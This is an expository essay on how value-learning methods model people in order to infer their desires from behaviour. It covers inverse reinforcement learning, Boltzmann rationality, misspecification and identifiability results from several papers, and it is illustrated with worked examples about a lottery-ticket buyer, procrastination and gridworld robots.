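# Human models in value learning: how much structure to put between behaviour and desire

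## How can a model of people show what they want?

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI acquire human values from data about people, because nobody knows how to write those values down for it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by trial and error, needs a number to maximise. In chess the number is obvious: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Most of what people want has no such score. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, gives an example from earlier work, which is that the theory offers no guidance on which score would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg.

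The AI has to infer what people want from what they do and say. Suppose a man walks out into the rain without an umbrella. He may like getting wet, he may have missed the forecast, or he may have meant to take the umbrella and forgotten. A helpful assistant would do something different in each case. To choose among these explanations, the AI needs a human model, which describes how a person's desires (whatever the person wants and the AI ought to serve) combine with other factors to produce the recorded acts and answers. The other factors cause most of the difficulty, because a model that omits them implies that the man likes rain, while one that includes enough of them makes his walk compatible with any desire.

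### Reward function, policy, planner

Researchers usually make this precise with three objects. A reward function represents the person's desires by assigning a number to each action in each situation. A policy specifies what the person does in every situation, or how likely each action is. The planner is the part of the human model that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's errors and biases.

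A perfectly rational planner calculates the value of each action by adding the action's immediate reward to the value of the situations it is likely to lead to, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. It then picks the action with the highest value. *Human irrationality* (2021) builds a set of irrational planners by altering one term of this calculation at a time. Changing how rewards register produces a loss-averse person, who minds a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. Changing the sum of present reward and future value can produce a greedy person, who chooses whatever gives the most reward now. The reward function is the same throughout and only the behaviour differs, so behaviour alone is an unreliable guide to the reward function.

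Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. It assumes something about how a person plans, then searches for the reward function that would have led such a planner to behave that way. Imitation learning copies the person's policy without explaining why they act as they do, so it offers little guidance once the situation changes, whereas a reward function can still apply. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit 360 million parameters, capturing how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Routes recommended on that basis improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

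Driving is an easy case, though, because people repeat their trips and find out within the hour whether the route was a good one. Even there, IRL faces what the survey calls the identification problem, which is that several reward functions can account for the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward function that gives zero to everything makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. A hidden quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would settle its value, and the reward function here is not identifiable from behaviour alone.

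### Boltzmann rationality

A model that assumes people plan perfectly rationally gives zero probability to a person choosing the worse of two options. If the person does so even once, the observation rules out every reward function that ranks those options correctly. The model therefore has to give mistakes some probability.

The usual way of doing so is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

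$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value the planner computes for action $a$ in situation $s$, and the denominator sums over every available action so that the probabilities add up to one. The constant $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is uniformly random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfect rationality. Errors are random, but at $\beta = 1$ large ones are rare. Given two options, the person takes the better one about 73% of the time if their values differ by one unit, 95% if they differ by three, and more than 99% if they differ by five.

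*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the exponential form by assuming a person who settles for good enough. If all we know about her is that her choices earn, on average, a reward within some margin of the best available, many probability distributions over her choices are possible. We choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the most spread-out, because any other would add further assumptions about her. The result is the Boltzmann formula, with a $\beta$ that falls as the margin widens. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions another justification, borrowed from thermodynamics, in which the person uses energy to find out which option is best.

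The entropy argument is good if an observer knows only how much worse off a person's mistakes leave them on average. It is much weaker if the observer also knows that people overestimate small chances or put off unpleasant tasks, because the formula has no term for this knowledge.

Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption, and the difference matters for inferring desires. They assume that a person always takes the option she likes best, but that her liking includes momentary influences the observer can't see. If these influences follow the extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, her choices look to the observer exactly like Boltzmann choices, as Rawat and Rust explain. So when she takes an option she usually passes over, the frequencies of her choices can't show whether she slipped or, as the economists assume, wanted it just then.

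*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes Boltzmann rationality as the standard model of human decision-making for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of a language model's outputs, and a reward function fitted to their comparisons then steers further training. The standard approach treats $\beta$ as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback. The paper proposes varying $\beta$ so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less.

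A fixed $\beta$ can't express an error that goes in the same direction every time. This problem is called misspecification, which means that the process producing the behaviour is not among those the model allows. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) concludes that if Boltzmann rationality fails to explain what people do even when the researcher already knows their reward, then nobody can use the model to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone.

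### One more level of indirection

The obvious response is to put more into the model. Charlie Steiner, who writes independently on value learning, discussed how much more in a short comment on *Full toy model for preference learning*, a post in which Stuart Armstrong combines the contradictory preferences of an imaginary sorting robot into a single utility function. Steiner wrote that human models need "precisely one more level of indirection" than Armstrong's toy model. With too few levels, you end up fitting human examples with a model that doesn't fit human behaviour, while a model with too many predicts correctly but contains nothing you can identify as the desires.

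The comment's exact date is not established. Armstrong's post was public by 13 November 2019, when an issue of the Alignment Newsletter linked to it. Steiner mentions having gone back to the post, so the comment came some time after it.

His example is surveys. People have trouble keeping to a consistent scale when the things they rate differ in value by several orders of magnitude, and they don't realize it. A model that treats their answers as direct reports of desire will learn the distortion too. The missing level here is the step between what a person feels and what they write on the form, and he would like a model to learn about that step from data other than surveys.

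"Precisely" is a strong word for what he himself introduces as a general feeling. He offers no argument for the number one, and he doesn't say how to count levels. A workable reading is to count one level for each separately modelled step between the desire and the recorded act or answer. That is an interpretation of Steiner and he may have had something looser in mind, but it makes the claim definite enough to examine. On this reading the possible steps come in the following order:

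desire → belief → planning → choice noise → act or answer

Belief covers what the person takes the situation to be and what she expects to follow from each action. Planning turns beliefs and desires into a value for each action, perhaps by looking only a few steps ahead. Choice noise can lead her to take an option other than the one she values most. These three together make up the planner. If the record is an answer rather than an act, there is a further step, reporting, in which the person turns an inner evaluation into an answer to a question. The part of the human model that describes this step is the response model.

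| Human model | Steps it names between desire and record |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational person | Planning |
| Boltzmann-rational person | Planning, choice noise |
| Boltzmann-rational person who may be misinformed | Belief, planning, choice noise |
| The same person filling in a survey | Belief, planning, choice noise, reporting |
| Unstructured predictor | None |

When people infer what someone wants, they seem to account for at least that person's beliefs and biases, without being told to. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans and two co-authors, 2015) presents models that infer preferences together with beliefs and biases. Human subjects were given the same observations of someone's choices as the model and, like the model, explained the choices by systematic departures from optimal behaviour.

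The unstructured predictor in the last row of the table is hard to place. An example is a large neural network trained only to guess what a person will do next. It may contain a hundred layers of computation, but nobody has labelled any of them as belief or planning, or labelled anything as the desire from which the steps would start. It has no named steps, yet it predicts well and has no desires to point to, which are the comment's symptoms of too many levels. So a single scale from too few named steps to too many can't be quite right, because having too many and having none cause different problems.

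### A lottery ticket

A small calculation brings out how the steps interact. A person passes a kiosk every day and either buys a lottery ticket or doesn't. Not buying is worth 0 to her. Buying is truly worth −1, since the ticket costs more than her real chance of winning is worth to her. But she overrates the odds, and the overestimate adds 1.4 to how valuable the ticket appears. Its apparent value is therefore −1 + 1.4 = 0.4, and with $\beta = 1$ she buys with probability

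$$\frac{e^{0.4}}{1 + e^{0.4}} \approx 0.60$$

A Boltzmann model with no belief step can produce a purchase rate of 60% only if a ticket is worth +0.4 to her, so fitting it yields that value as her desire. The sign is wrong, and an AI that acted on the estimate would buy her tickets. More data makes this worse in one respect, because the 95% interval narrows around an estimate that is 1.4 units from the truth. The interval runs from roughly 0 to 0.8 after 100 observed days, and from 0.36 to 0.44 after 10,000. The model's designers could not detect the error from the purchase record, because the model predicts her purchases perfectly well.

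Adding a belief step removes the false confidence. Write $d$ for the desire and $b$ for the error that her beliefs contribute. The probability of buying now depends on $d + b$, and a rate of 60% tells us that

$$d + b = 0.4$$

and nothing else. The true pair, $d = -1$ and $b = 1.4$, fits. So does $d = 0.4$ with no error at all, and so does $d = 2$ with $b = -1.6$, which describes a keen gambler who underrates her chances. Ten thousand more days at the kiosk would pin down the sum ever more tightly and leave the split exactly where it was. (If $\beta$ is unknown as well, even the sum is known only up to scale.) The model with the extra step is more honest and, so far, less useful.

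A different kind of observation could help. Suppose somebody teaches her the true odds, and she then buys 27% of the time. Since $e^{-1}/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.27$, the sum of desire and error must now be −1. If the lesson removed the error completely, then $b$ is now zero, the desire is −1, and the earlier error was 1.4, which are the true values.

But the conclusion depends on that "if", and the purchases don't establish it. Perhaps the lesson corrected only part of the error and she still overrates the ticket by 0.5. Then her desire is −1.5 and the original error was 1.9, and both observed rates fit as well as before. Or perhaps she never had the odds wrong. The ticket really was worth +0.4 to her because she enjoyed an evening of daydreaming about the money, and the lesson spoiled the fun. In that case $b$ was always zero and the lesson changed the desire itself. The designers could quiz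 her on the odds to narrow things down, but they would need another model to interpret her answers. The quiz also wouldn't tell them whether losing the daydream corrected a mistake or deprived her of a pleasure. To decide that, they need a normative assumption about what counts as a desire or a mistake, which observation alone cannot establish.

### An unfixed desire and an absent one

The model with a belief step represents the desire as an explicit variable, $d$, and predicts how her behaviour would change if $d$ changed. The only difficulty is that the data don't determine the value of $d$. This failure of identifiability isn't specific to lottery tickets. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no policy splits uniquely into a planner and a reward function. The problem is still well posed. One can say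 what is missing, look for a new kind of evidence, or state an assumption that others can dispute.

A neural network that has learned to predict the same woman correctly gives 60% before the lesson and 27% after it. But it has no value of $d$ to be uncertain about, because none of its variables is the desire. Observing more purchases won't add such a variable, and neither will the lesson about the odds, since the network will just predict the drop. A complete physical description of her body would also predict the trip to the kiosk without using the concepts of wanting or being mistaken. Those concepts belong to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, the practice of describing and predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Someone has to define what would count as a desire in the network before anyone can measure it.

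Some models fall between these cases. A designer might label one part of a large network "desire" and then train the whole network for accuracy alone. That part need not represent desire, since the rest of the network can compensate for whatever it holds, much as $b$ makes up for any value of $d$. Whether to call such a desire unfixed or absent is partly a matter of taste, but the designer's next step depends on it. If the desire is a well-defined variable with an unsettled value, the designer needs evidence or an assumption that separates it from the errors around it. If it is only a label, the designer first has to give the labelled part a definite role in producing behaviour.

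## What goes wrong when the model is too simple for how people behave?

The simplest human model that contains a desire has one step, planning, and assumes that the person plans perfectly, so it treats every mistake as something the person wanted. Under this model, a man who drives without his seatbelt values going unbelted more than the protection, and people who buy whatever a clever advertisement puts in front of them wanted it. Humanity puts rather little effort into its own survival, which would mean that people don't much mind whether it survives. An AI that learned desires this way would try to preserve mistakes such as driving without a seatbelt for future generations.

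### On what grounds is it a mistake?

Driving without a seatbelt may not be a mistake. Belts chafe, and buckling up takes a few seconds on every trip. A man who cares a great deal about comfort and very little about a small chance of death makes no error by leaving his off. Speeding is usually foolish too, but perhaps not with a badly injured friend in the car.

An act is irrational only if it conflicts with something else the person wants, and whether it does depends on how we describe the person. Suppose a man leaves his seat belt off. If we describe him as a collection of atoms, predict his next movement from physics, and assign the highest utility to that movement, he is perfectly rational, and would have been whatever he did. The conflict appears only when we take the intentional stance and say that he wants to live, believes that seat belts save lives, and leaves his off anyway. He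 doesn't seem to be irrational in any sense independent of that way of describing people.

The objection is right, but it doesn't help the rational model. There is a reward function that makes driving without a seatbelt always correct, and the worry is that a badly designed AI would settle on it. People who know the man would ascribe a different one to him. They might point out that he always buckles in his daughter, but the rational model can explain that too, by assuming he values her life far above his own.

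### Errors that all go the same way

Boltzmann rationality allows for occasional mistakes. If a man leaves his seat belt off on one trip in twenty, the model can treat that as noise and still imply that he values wearing it. But if he leaves it off on fourteen trips in twenty, the model implies that he prefers not to wear it, even if he would rather wear it. This is because, in a choice between two options, the Boltzmann formula gives the better one a probability above one half for every positive $\beta$. Changing $\beta$ therefore changes the size of the inferred preference but never its sign. Many people follow their bad habits more than half the time, and the model can't represent those habits as mistakes.

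Procrastination is a good test because the error repeats every day. Suppose a woman has nine days to file a tax return. Filing is worth 3 to her, the tedium costs 1, and each day of delay takes 0.1 off the refund. A perfectly rational person who cared about the refund would file on the first day. Suppose an observer uses the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 5$ to compare two hypotheses, that filing is worth 3 to her and that it is worth nothing. If she cares, waiting costs her 0.1, so the formula gives a 0.38 probability that she waits on any day before the last. If she doesn't care, the probability is 0.99. After six days of waiting, the odds have moved about 330 to 1 towards her not caring. She files on the ninth day, which is strong evidence that she does care, but the odds are still 15 to 1 that she doesn't.

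She gives everything beyond today only 80% of its weight. On the first morning, filing today is worth −1 + 0.8 × 3 = 1.4 to her, and filing tomorrow is worth 0.8 × (2.9 − 1) = 1.52. Filing tomorrow looks better every morning until no days are left. An observer who also has to estimate $\beta$ may do a little better, since he can conclude that she is merely erratic, but then he learns hardly anything about how much she values the refund.

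Long plans cause a different problem, because choosing between models by their accuracy can select the wrong desire. Suppose a student does dull exercises on 99 evenings and sits an exam on the hundredth day. A model that assumes she enjoys dull exercises predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that assumes she wants to pass predicts all 100 if its account of her planning is perfect, but only 98 if it misjudges two of the evenings. The first model is then chosen, and its error shows only when something changes. If the university waived the exam, that model would predict that she carries on with the exercises.

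More detailed observations might allow the better theory to predict behaviour more accurately. For example, someone studying for an exam skips the chapters it doesn't cover, while someone who just likes exercises has no reason to. However, similar hopes have failed before. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet language models built without that structure predicted the next word better than models built with it.

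The errors can start earlier, when software turns a recording into a list of actions. Suppose a passenger attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. A program that labels video will list "hits passenger" alongside "lowers landing gear", and IRL will infer a desire from both. Whoever chose the program has assumed, probably without noticing, that a reflex is evidence of what someone values, which is a contested claim about the mind.

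### Options the person never had

The denominator of the Boltzmann formula sums over every option the person had, so anyone who uses the formula has to list those options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who notices only an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it, missing a cheaper pack with more peanuts in the same shop. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

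If a shopper notices only the flashy pack, she is certain to buy it whatever her desires are, so the purchase is no evidence about them. But if the model assumes she chose between both packs, with $\beta = 1$, each purchase multiplies by $e$ (about 2.7) the odds that she prefers the flashy pack by one unit rather than the plain one by one unit. After ten shopping trips, even odds become about 22,000 to 1, entirely because the model is wrong about what she noticed.

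To find out how much such errors matter, Freedman and colleagues simulated robots crossing a 20 by 20 grid with patches of lava. Reaching the far corner earned 2 points, but the robot did not know how the person valued lava or each step. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from one list of routes, and the robot interpreted it using another list. The researchers measured regret, here the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong list instead of the right one. Regret can be negative, because the wrong list occasionally leads to a better guess. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mismatch.

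| Routes on the robot's list, compared with the person's | Did the person have the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Some extra | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most of these errors did no harm. The last row is bad because of a few disasters, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7 points. Inference goes most wrong when the person has only poor routes and chooses the best of them, while the robot's list contains that route and several better ones but none that is worse. To the robot, she seems to have chosen the longest route with the most lava over every alternative, so it infers that she wants length and lava when she actually wants to avoid both.

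Including options the person didn't have does little harm when she did have the best one, and on average it slightly helped. The model treats her as having turned down the extra routes, which she would have done if they had been available. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero if she would choose the same route from either list and if the list she had and the list the model assumes are equally likely to be swapped. They suggest erring towards a long list.

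The random lists in these trials don't closely resemble human oversights. In a more realistic trial, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests an endpoint to most people. The robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. That one difference produced a regret of 0.666, about a third of the value of reaching the goal.

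### How wrong can the model be?

Nobody is going to remove all these errors. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) remark that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. The practical question is whether a mostly accurate human model leads to mostly accurate inferences about desires. If it does, misspecification is a minor problem that more psychological research will gradually reduce. If a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred desires, the problem may be insurmountable.

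Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one result on each side. They write the reward function in terms of parameters $\theta$ and infer these by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values under which the assumed model makes the recorded actions most probable. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's true policy $P$ and the assumed policy $Q$:

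$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

This divergence is the average, over what the person really does, of the logarithm of each action's true probability divided by the probability the model gives it. It is zero if the policies match and infinite if the person does something the model rules out. The woman in the lottery calculation buys a ticket on 60% of days, while a Boltzmann model given her true desire of −1 would predict 27%. The divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.27) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.73), or about 0.238.

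Their Theorem 2 shows that a small error in the human model can lead to a large error in the inferred parameters when a task has a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to turn a wheel. For any assumed model, any recorded dataset and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person whose policy stays within that margin of the model in every situation and whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones, but whose true parameters are far from the inferred ones. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two sets of parameters under consideration.

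Hong and colleagues construct a person whose reward the algorithm gets badly wrong. They start from the assumed model and pick a true reward far from the inferred one. For that reward only, they raise the probability of actions in tiny intervals around each recorded action. The policy as a whole hardly changes because the intervals are so narrow, but the likelihood of the data changes greatly because every recorded action falls inside one. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and people with a high $\theta$ prefer high numbers. Someone chooses 1, so the algorithm infers a $\theta$ near 1. The person's true $\theta$ is near 0, but they are a billion times more likely to choose actions in a tiny interval right beside 1 than the assumed model predicts.

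They reasonably call the construction adversarial, because a real person's biases exist before anybody records anything. To reproduce the theorem's result, those biases would have to affect exactly the recorded actions and not others that are almost identical. Still, the theorem rules out a general guarantee, so any reassuring result has to assume something about the person.

### A bound on the error, and a lottery ticket

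The extra assumption is that policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. As a parameter varies, the log-probability of a given action traces a curve. Strong log-concavity requires every such curve to bend downwards, everywhere, by at least some positive amount $c$. Under that condition, Theorem 3 gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[ D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi) \right]$$

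The left side is the squared distance between the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$, averaged over datasets. The right side is the divergence between the true policy $\pi^*$ and the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$ at the true parameters, averaged over the situations $s$ that the person gets into.

With plenty of data, the inferred parameters fit the person's choices under the assumed model at least as well as the true ones do. The difference in fit is at most the divergence, because no policy fits her choices better than her own. If the curve bends by at least $c$, the difference is also at least $c/2$ times the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. So the squared distance is at most $2/c$ times the divergence.

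In the lottery ticket example, the Boltzmann model gives a desire of 0.4 when the true desire is −1, so the squared error is 1.4² = 1.96. For a choice between two options, the bend equals the probability of buying times the probability of not buying. The theorem's condition covers both policies. If desires range from −1 to 1, the bend is smallest for her true policy at a desire of 1, where she would buy on 92% of days. That makes $c$ about 0.076 and the bound about 6.25. The error is within the bound, but the bound is no use here because no two desires in the range have a squared distance above 4.

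The short argument needs only the assumed model's bend, which is at least 0.197 on this range. That lowers the limit to about 2.4, close to the true 1.96, though it still allows the AI to get the sign wrong. The limit loosens quickly as the range of possible desires grows, reaching about 72 for desires between −5 and 5. If a desire could be any number, no positive $c$ would exist, because a person's choices hardly change once she is nearly certain what to pick.

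Log-concavity can fail in simple tasks too. Intuitively, it requires that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample, a 3 by 3 grid in which moving up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

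They also use the size of particular biases to derive upper limits on the divergence. A discount factor is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later, and for short-sightedness the limit grows with the gap between the person's discount factor and the model's. With five possible actions, a maximum reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 for the model and 0.9 for the person, the formula allows a divergence of up to 1,200. By comparison, the lottery ticket example had a divergence of only 0.238, and the inferred desire there had the wrong sign.

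### What the experiments found

The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. Hong and colleagues built three 8 by 4 gridworlds in which a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or carry on past lava to a goal worth 3. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The algorithm assumed the person was noisily optimal and inferred the goal's value from 64 candidates ranging from 1 to 4. The person actually either underestimated the chance of going astray or was short-sighted. As the researchers made these biases stronger, the divergence and the reward error rose together. The error grew less than proportionally, and it was small when the divergence was small.

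The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The unknown was the pad's horizontal position, which had 32 candidate values, and the researchers drew ten datasets of 10,000 observations each. Some simulated players misjudged the power of their thrusters, and others hadn't finished learning the game.

Finally, the researchers had ten real people play a simplified version and trained a policy to imitate their pooled play. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had travelled far enough sideways. The researchers then blended more and more of the imitation policy into a model that assumed near-optimal play. The inferred position of the pad grew more accurate as they did this, and they saw no sign of a small model error producing a terrible estimate.

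This is evidence that Theorem 2's disasters are not typical, but it comes from easy cases. Each experiment had only one unknown number. Blending in the human policy also moves the model straight towards the truth, and a researcher can do that only if she already knows the true policy. If she adds impatience to a model of a person who is actually forgetful, she can't be sure that the model is getting closer to the truth. Hong and colleagues conclude that, where their assumptions hold, refining the human model will steadily improve the inferred reward. However, they have shown only that an upper limit on the error falls, and the error itself could still rise along the way.

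They also assume that exactly one setting of the parameters fits the person best. They admit that this is a strong assumption, but they regard identifiability as a separate subject. The assumption is harmless for a Boltzmann model of the ticket buyer, since a 60% purchase rate corresponds to one desire. But once the model has a belief step, her purchases determine only the sum of the desire and the error in her beliefs, so the curve doesn't bend when one rises as the other falls. Then $c$ is zero and the theorem gives no limit. The theorem therefore helps with the Boltzmann model, which yields the wrong sign, but not with the belief model, whose many best fits include the right answer.

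### Which errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which departures from the standard models of behaviour make the inference fail. They count an inference as successful if the learned reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, gives the same ranking of all policies. They assume unlimited data and require success whatever the person's true reward function is.

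Besides perfect and Boltzmann rationality, there is the maximum-entropy model, in which people maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. It resembles Boltzmann rationality, except that the person takes her own future randomness into account when she plans, so she may quite often choose an action that would be second best for a perfect planner.

| Assumed model | Departures that leave the optimal policies right | Departures that leave the whole ranking right |
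|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often in every situation | A different $\beta$ only |
| Maximum-entropy | Those equivalent to a change of reward that leaves the optimal policies alone | A different weight on randomness only |

The row for Boltzmann rationality makes the earlier point about habits precise. Somebody who assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about nearly everything in how a person makes decisions and still learn what is best for her, as long as she does it more often than anything else. (Formally, she must also have some chance of taking every action, though Skalse and Abate think most algorithms could do without that condition.) The ticket buyer doesn't meet the main condition, because she buys on 60% of days even though not buying is better for her. If she had overrated the ticket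 by 0.6 instead of 1.4, she would have bought on 40% of days and the model would have given the right sign for her desire. An overestimate of 0.6 would still produce the wrong sign for a woman whose true desire was −0.3.

Errors in $\beta$ leave the full ranking correct. This is useful because $\beta$ is hard to measure, but it covers only mistakes about how noisy a person is. If the model has the wrong discount factor, or is wrong about how actions lead to consequences, none of the three can guarantee even the right optimal policies.

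In 2024 Skalse and Abate found that a nearly correct discount factor can still give results that are far from correct. A year earlier they had supposed that the results would be nearly correct too, but had left the question for later.

### Nearly right is not enough for a guarantee

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. To compute it, they remove differences that can't affect how policies rank, scale what remains to a standard size, and take half the ordinary distance between the results. A distance of 0.5 means roughly that the two reward functions are unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the standard models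 can't guarantee that the inferred reward function is within any distance below 0.5 of the true one. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

A small error in the assumed discount factor can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward function. Suppose the model assumes that a person values next year's rewards at 0.90 of this year's. To such a person, a loan that pays 90 now and costs 100 next year is worth nothing. Adding that loan to her reward function, with no way to escape the repayment, would not change her behaviour. Neither would adding a loan that pays 90,000 and costs 100,000. An algorithm that assumes 0.90 therefore can't tell from her behaviour which of these reward functions to return. But if she really uses 0.91, the small loan loses her 1 unit and the large one loses her 1,000, which may outweigh everything else she cares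 about. Because the loan can be any size, the error can be just as large when the gap between the discount factors is smaller.

Errors about consequences work similarly. On a slippery grid, for example, a person who tries to step right is equally likely to end up straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each outcome. Another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If each function gives the opposite rewards for the mirrored moves left, nobody can tell the two apart from her behaviour on the slippery grid. On dry ground, where she goes exactly where she steps, she wants to go right under the first function and left under the second.

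Skalse and Abate prove something similar about small disturbances of the observed policy. A model is continuous if a slight change in the reward changes the policy only slightly, which is true of both Boltzmann rationality and maximum entropy. No continuous model can guarantee that a small error in the policy produces only a small error in the reward. If a lottery ticket seems worth +0.01 to someone, she buys it 50.25% of the time, and if it seems worth −0.01, she buys it 49.75% of the time. Her behaviour is almost the same in both cases, though her desires are opposite. Excluding such weak desires by requiring every reward function to have some minimum size doesn't solve the problem, because a reward function can get its size from loans at exactly the person's own discount factor, which never affect a choice, while the preference that does affect her choices is still faint.

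### Worst cases and typical cases

Skalse and Abate criticise the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use to compare reward functions. It can be tiny between two functions that rank everything in opposite orders, as with rewards of +0.01 and −0.01. It can also be huge between two that rank everything the same way, since doubling every reward changes no ranking. Skalse and Abate add that in most real cases no single reward function fits best, and that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition which the earlier paper leaves mostly unexamined. These criticisms are fair, except perhaps the last, since Hong and colleagues do give a counterexample to their own assumption.

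The two papers reach different results on discounting because they let the algorithm infer different things. In the gridworld experiments, a slightly wrong discount factor produced a slightly wrong reward. Only the value of the goal was unknown, so the algorithm couldn't add a loan, meaning a reward received at one step and repaid at a later one. Skalse and Abate allow every transition from one situation to another to have its own reward, and according to the later theorem a slightly wrong discount factor can then produce a reward that has nothing to do with the true one. They agree that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, provided that the true one isn't among those ruled out. That condition is easy to check for a game with one landing pad, but for everything a person might want, it is a substantial claim about human nature that the behavioural data can't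 confirm.

Their results are also about worst cases, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if the algorithm would almost never return the bad one. A learner biased towards simple reward functions would probably not wrongly infer a loan of 90,000. Errors also shrank as the human model improved in the simulations in *Human irrationality*. So the typical case may well be as benign as Hong and colleagues hope, at least when there are few unknowns. But they concede that in some environments a small error in the reward would cause a large loss, so they don't try to bound how well an AI would perform with the reward it has learned.

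### Limiting mistakes without modelling them

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) avoids guessing how people err. It replaces the noise model with a declared limit on how far each person falls short of her best policy. The method keeps every reward function consistent with that limit, and when there are several demonstrators, it keeps only those consistent with all of them. Each new demonstration can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

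Before the lesson about the odds, the ticket buyer buys on 60% of days. Each ticket is truly worth −1 to her, so she loses 0.6 a day. If someone specifies that she loses at most that much, her desire for a ticket could be anywhere from −1 to 1.5. After the lesson, she buys on 27% of days and loses 0.27 a day. Adding that limit narrows the range to between −1 and 0.37, provided the lesson didn't change her desire. This range is imprecise but includes the true value, whereas a Boltzmann model fitted to her purchases before the lesson gave a precise but wrong value of 0.4.

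Kim and colleagues show that this advantage extends beyond the example. Maximum-likelihood methods tend to assign high reward to whatever people do often, even when it isn't what serves them best. For both a standard maximum-entropy method and one that learns from a ranking of demonstrators, they construct datasets on which that method's error stays above a fixed amount, while the guaranteed upper bound on their own method's error can be made arbitrarily small. In gridworlds and in fine-tuning a language model, their method also did better than the existing methods they tested.

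The result now depends on the declared limits. If somebody capped the ticket buyer's loss before the lesson at 0.5 a day, the range would start at −0.83 and exclude her true desire. A generous limit is safer but allows more reward functions, including the useless one that values everything equally. In a simulation, the experimenter can compute the right limit because they chose the true reward, but for a real ticket buyer, somebody has to judge how much she loses through her habit, which already requires some idea of what the tickets are worth to her.

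## Why does a model that predicts people perfectly still not say what they want?

If a human model goes wrong because it is too simple, the obvious remedy is one that predicts people better. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls the case of perfect prediction the "easy goal inference problem". You have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and you have to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants.

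Missing data can't explain a failure here, because the table already covers situations the person will never meet and includes her answer to every question anyone might ask her. The standard of success is also lenient. Even so, Christiano considers the problem wide open. He concentrates on it because he expects ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictors of human behaviour anyway, so the remaining work is whatever those predictors leave unsolved.

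### The model of mistakes

An AI with the complete table could do exactly what the person would do. For the ticket buyer, it would buy a lottery ticket on 60% of days. To serve her better than she serves herself, it also needs a model of her mistakes, so that it knows which of her choices to change. It should buy a ticket every day if her purchases reflect what a ticket is worth to her, but never if they come from overestimating the odds.

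Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" because it specifies what the AI should do differently from the person, and therefore which parts of her behaviour it should keep. We can't choose an error model by its predictive accuracy, because even a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets the AI imitate her.

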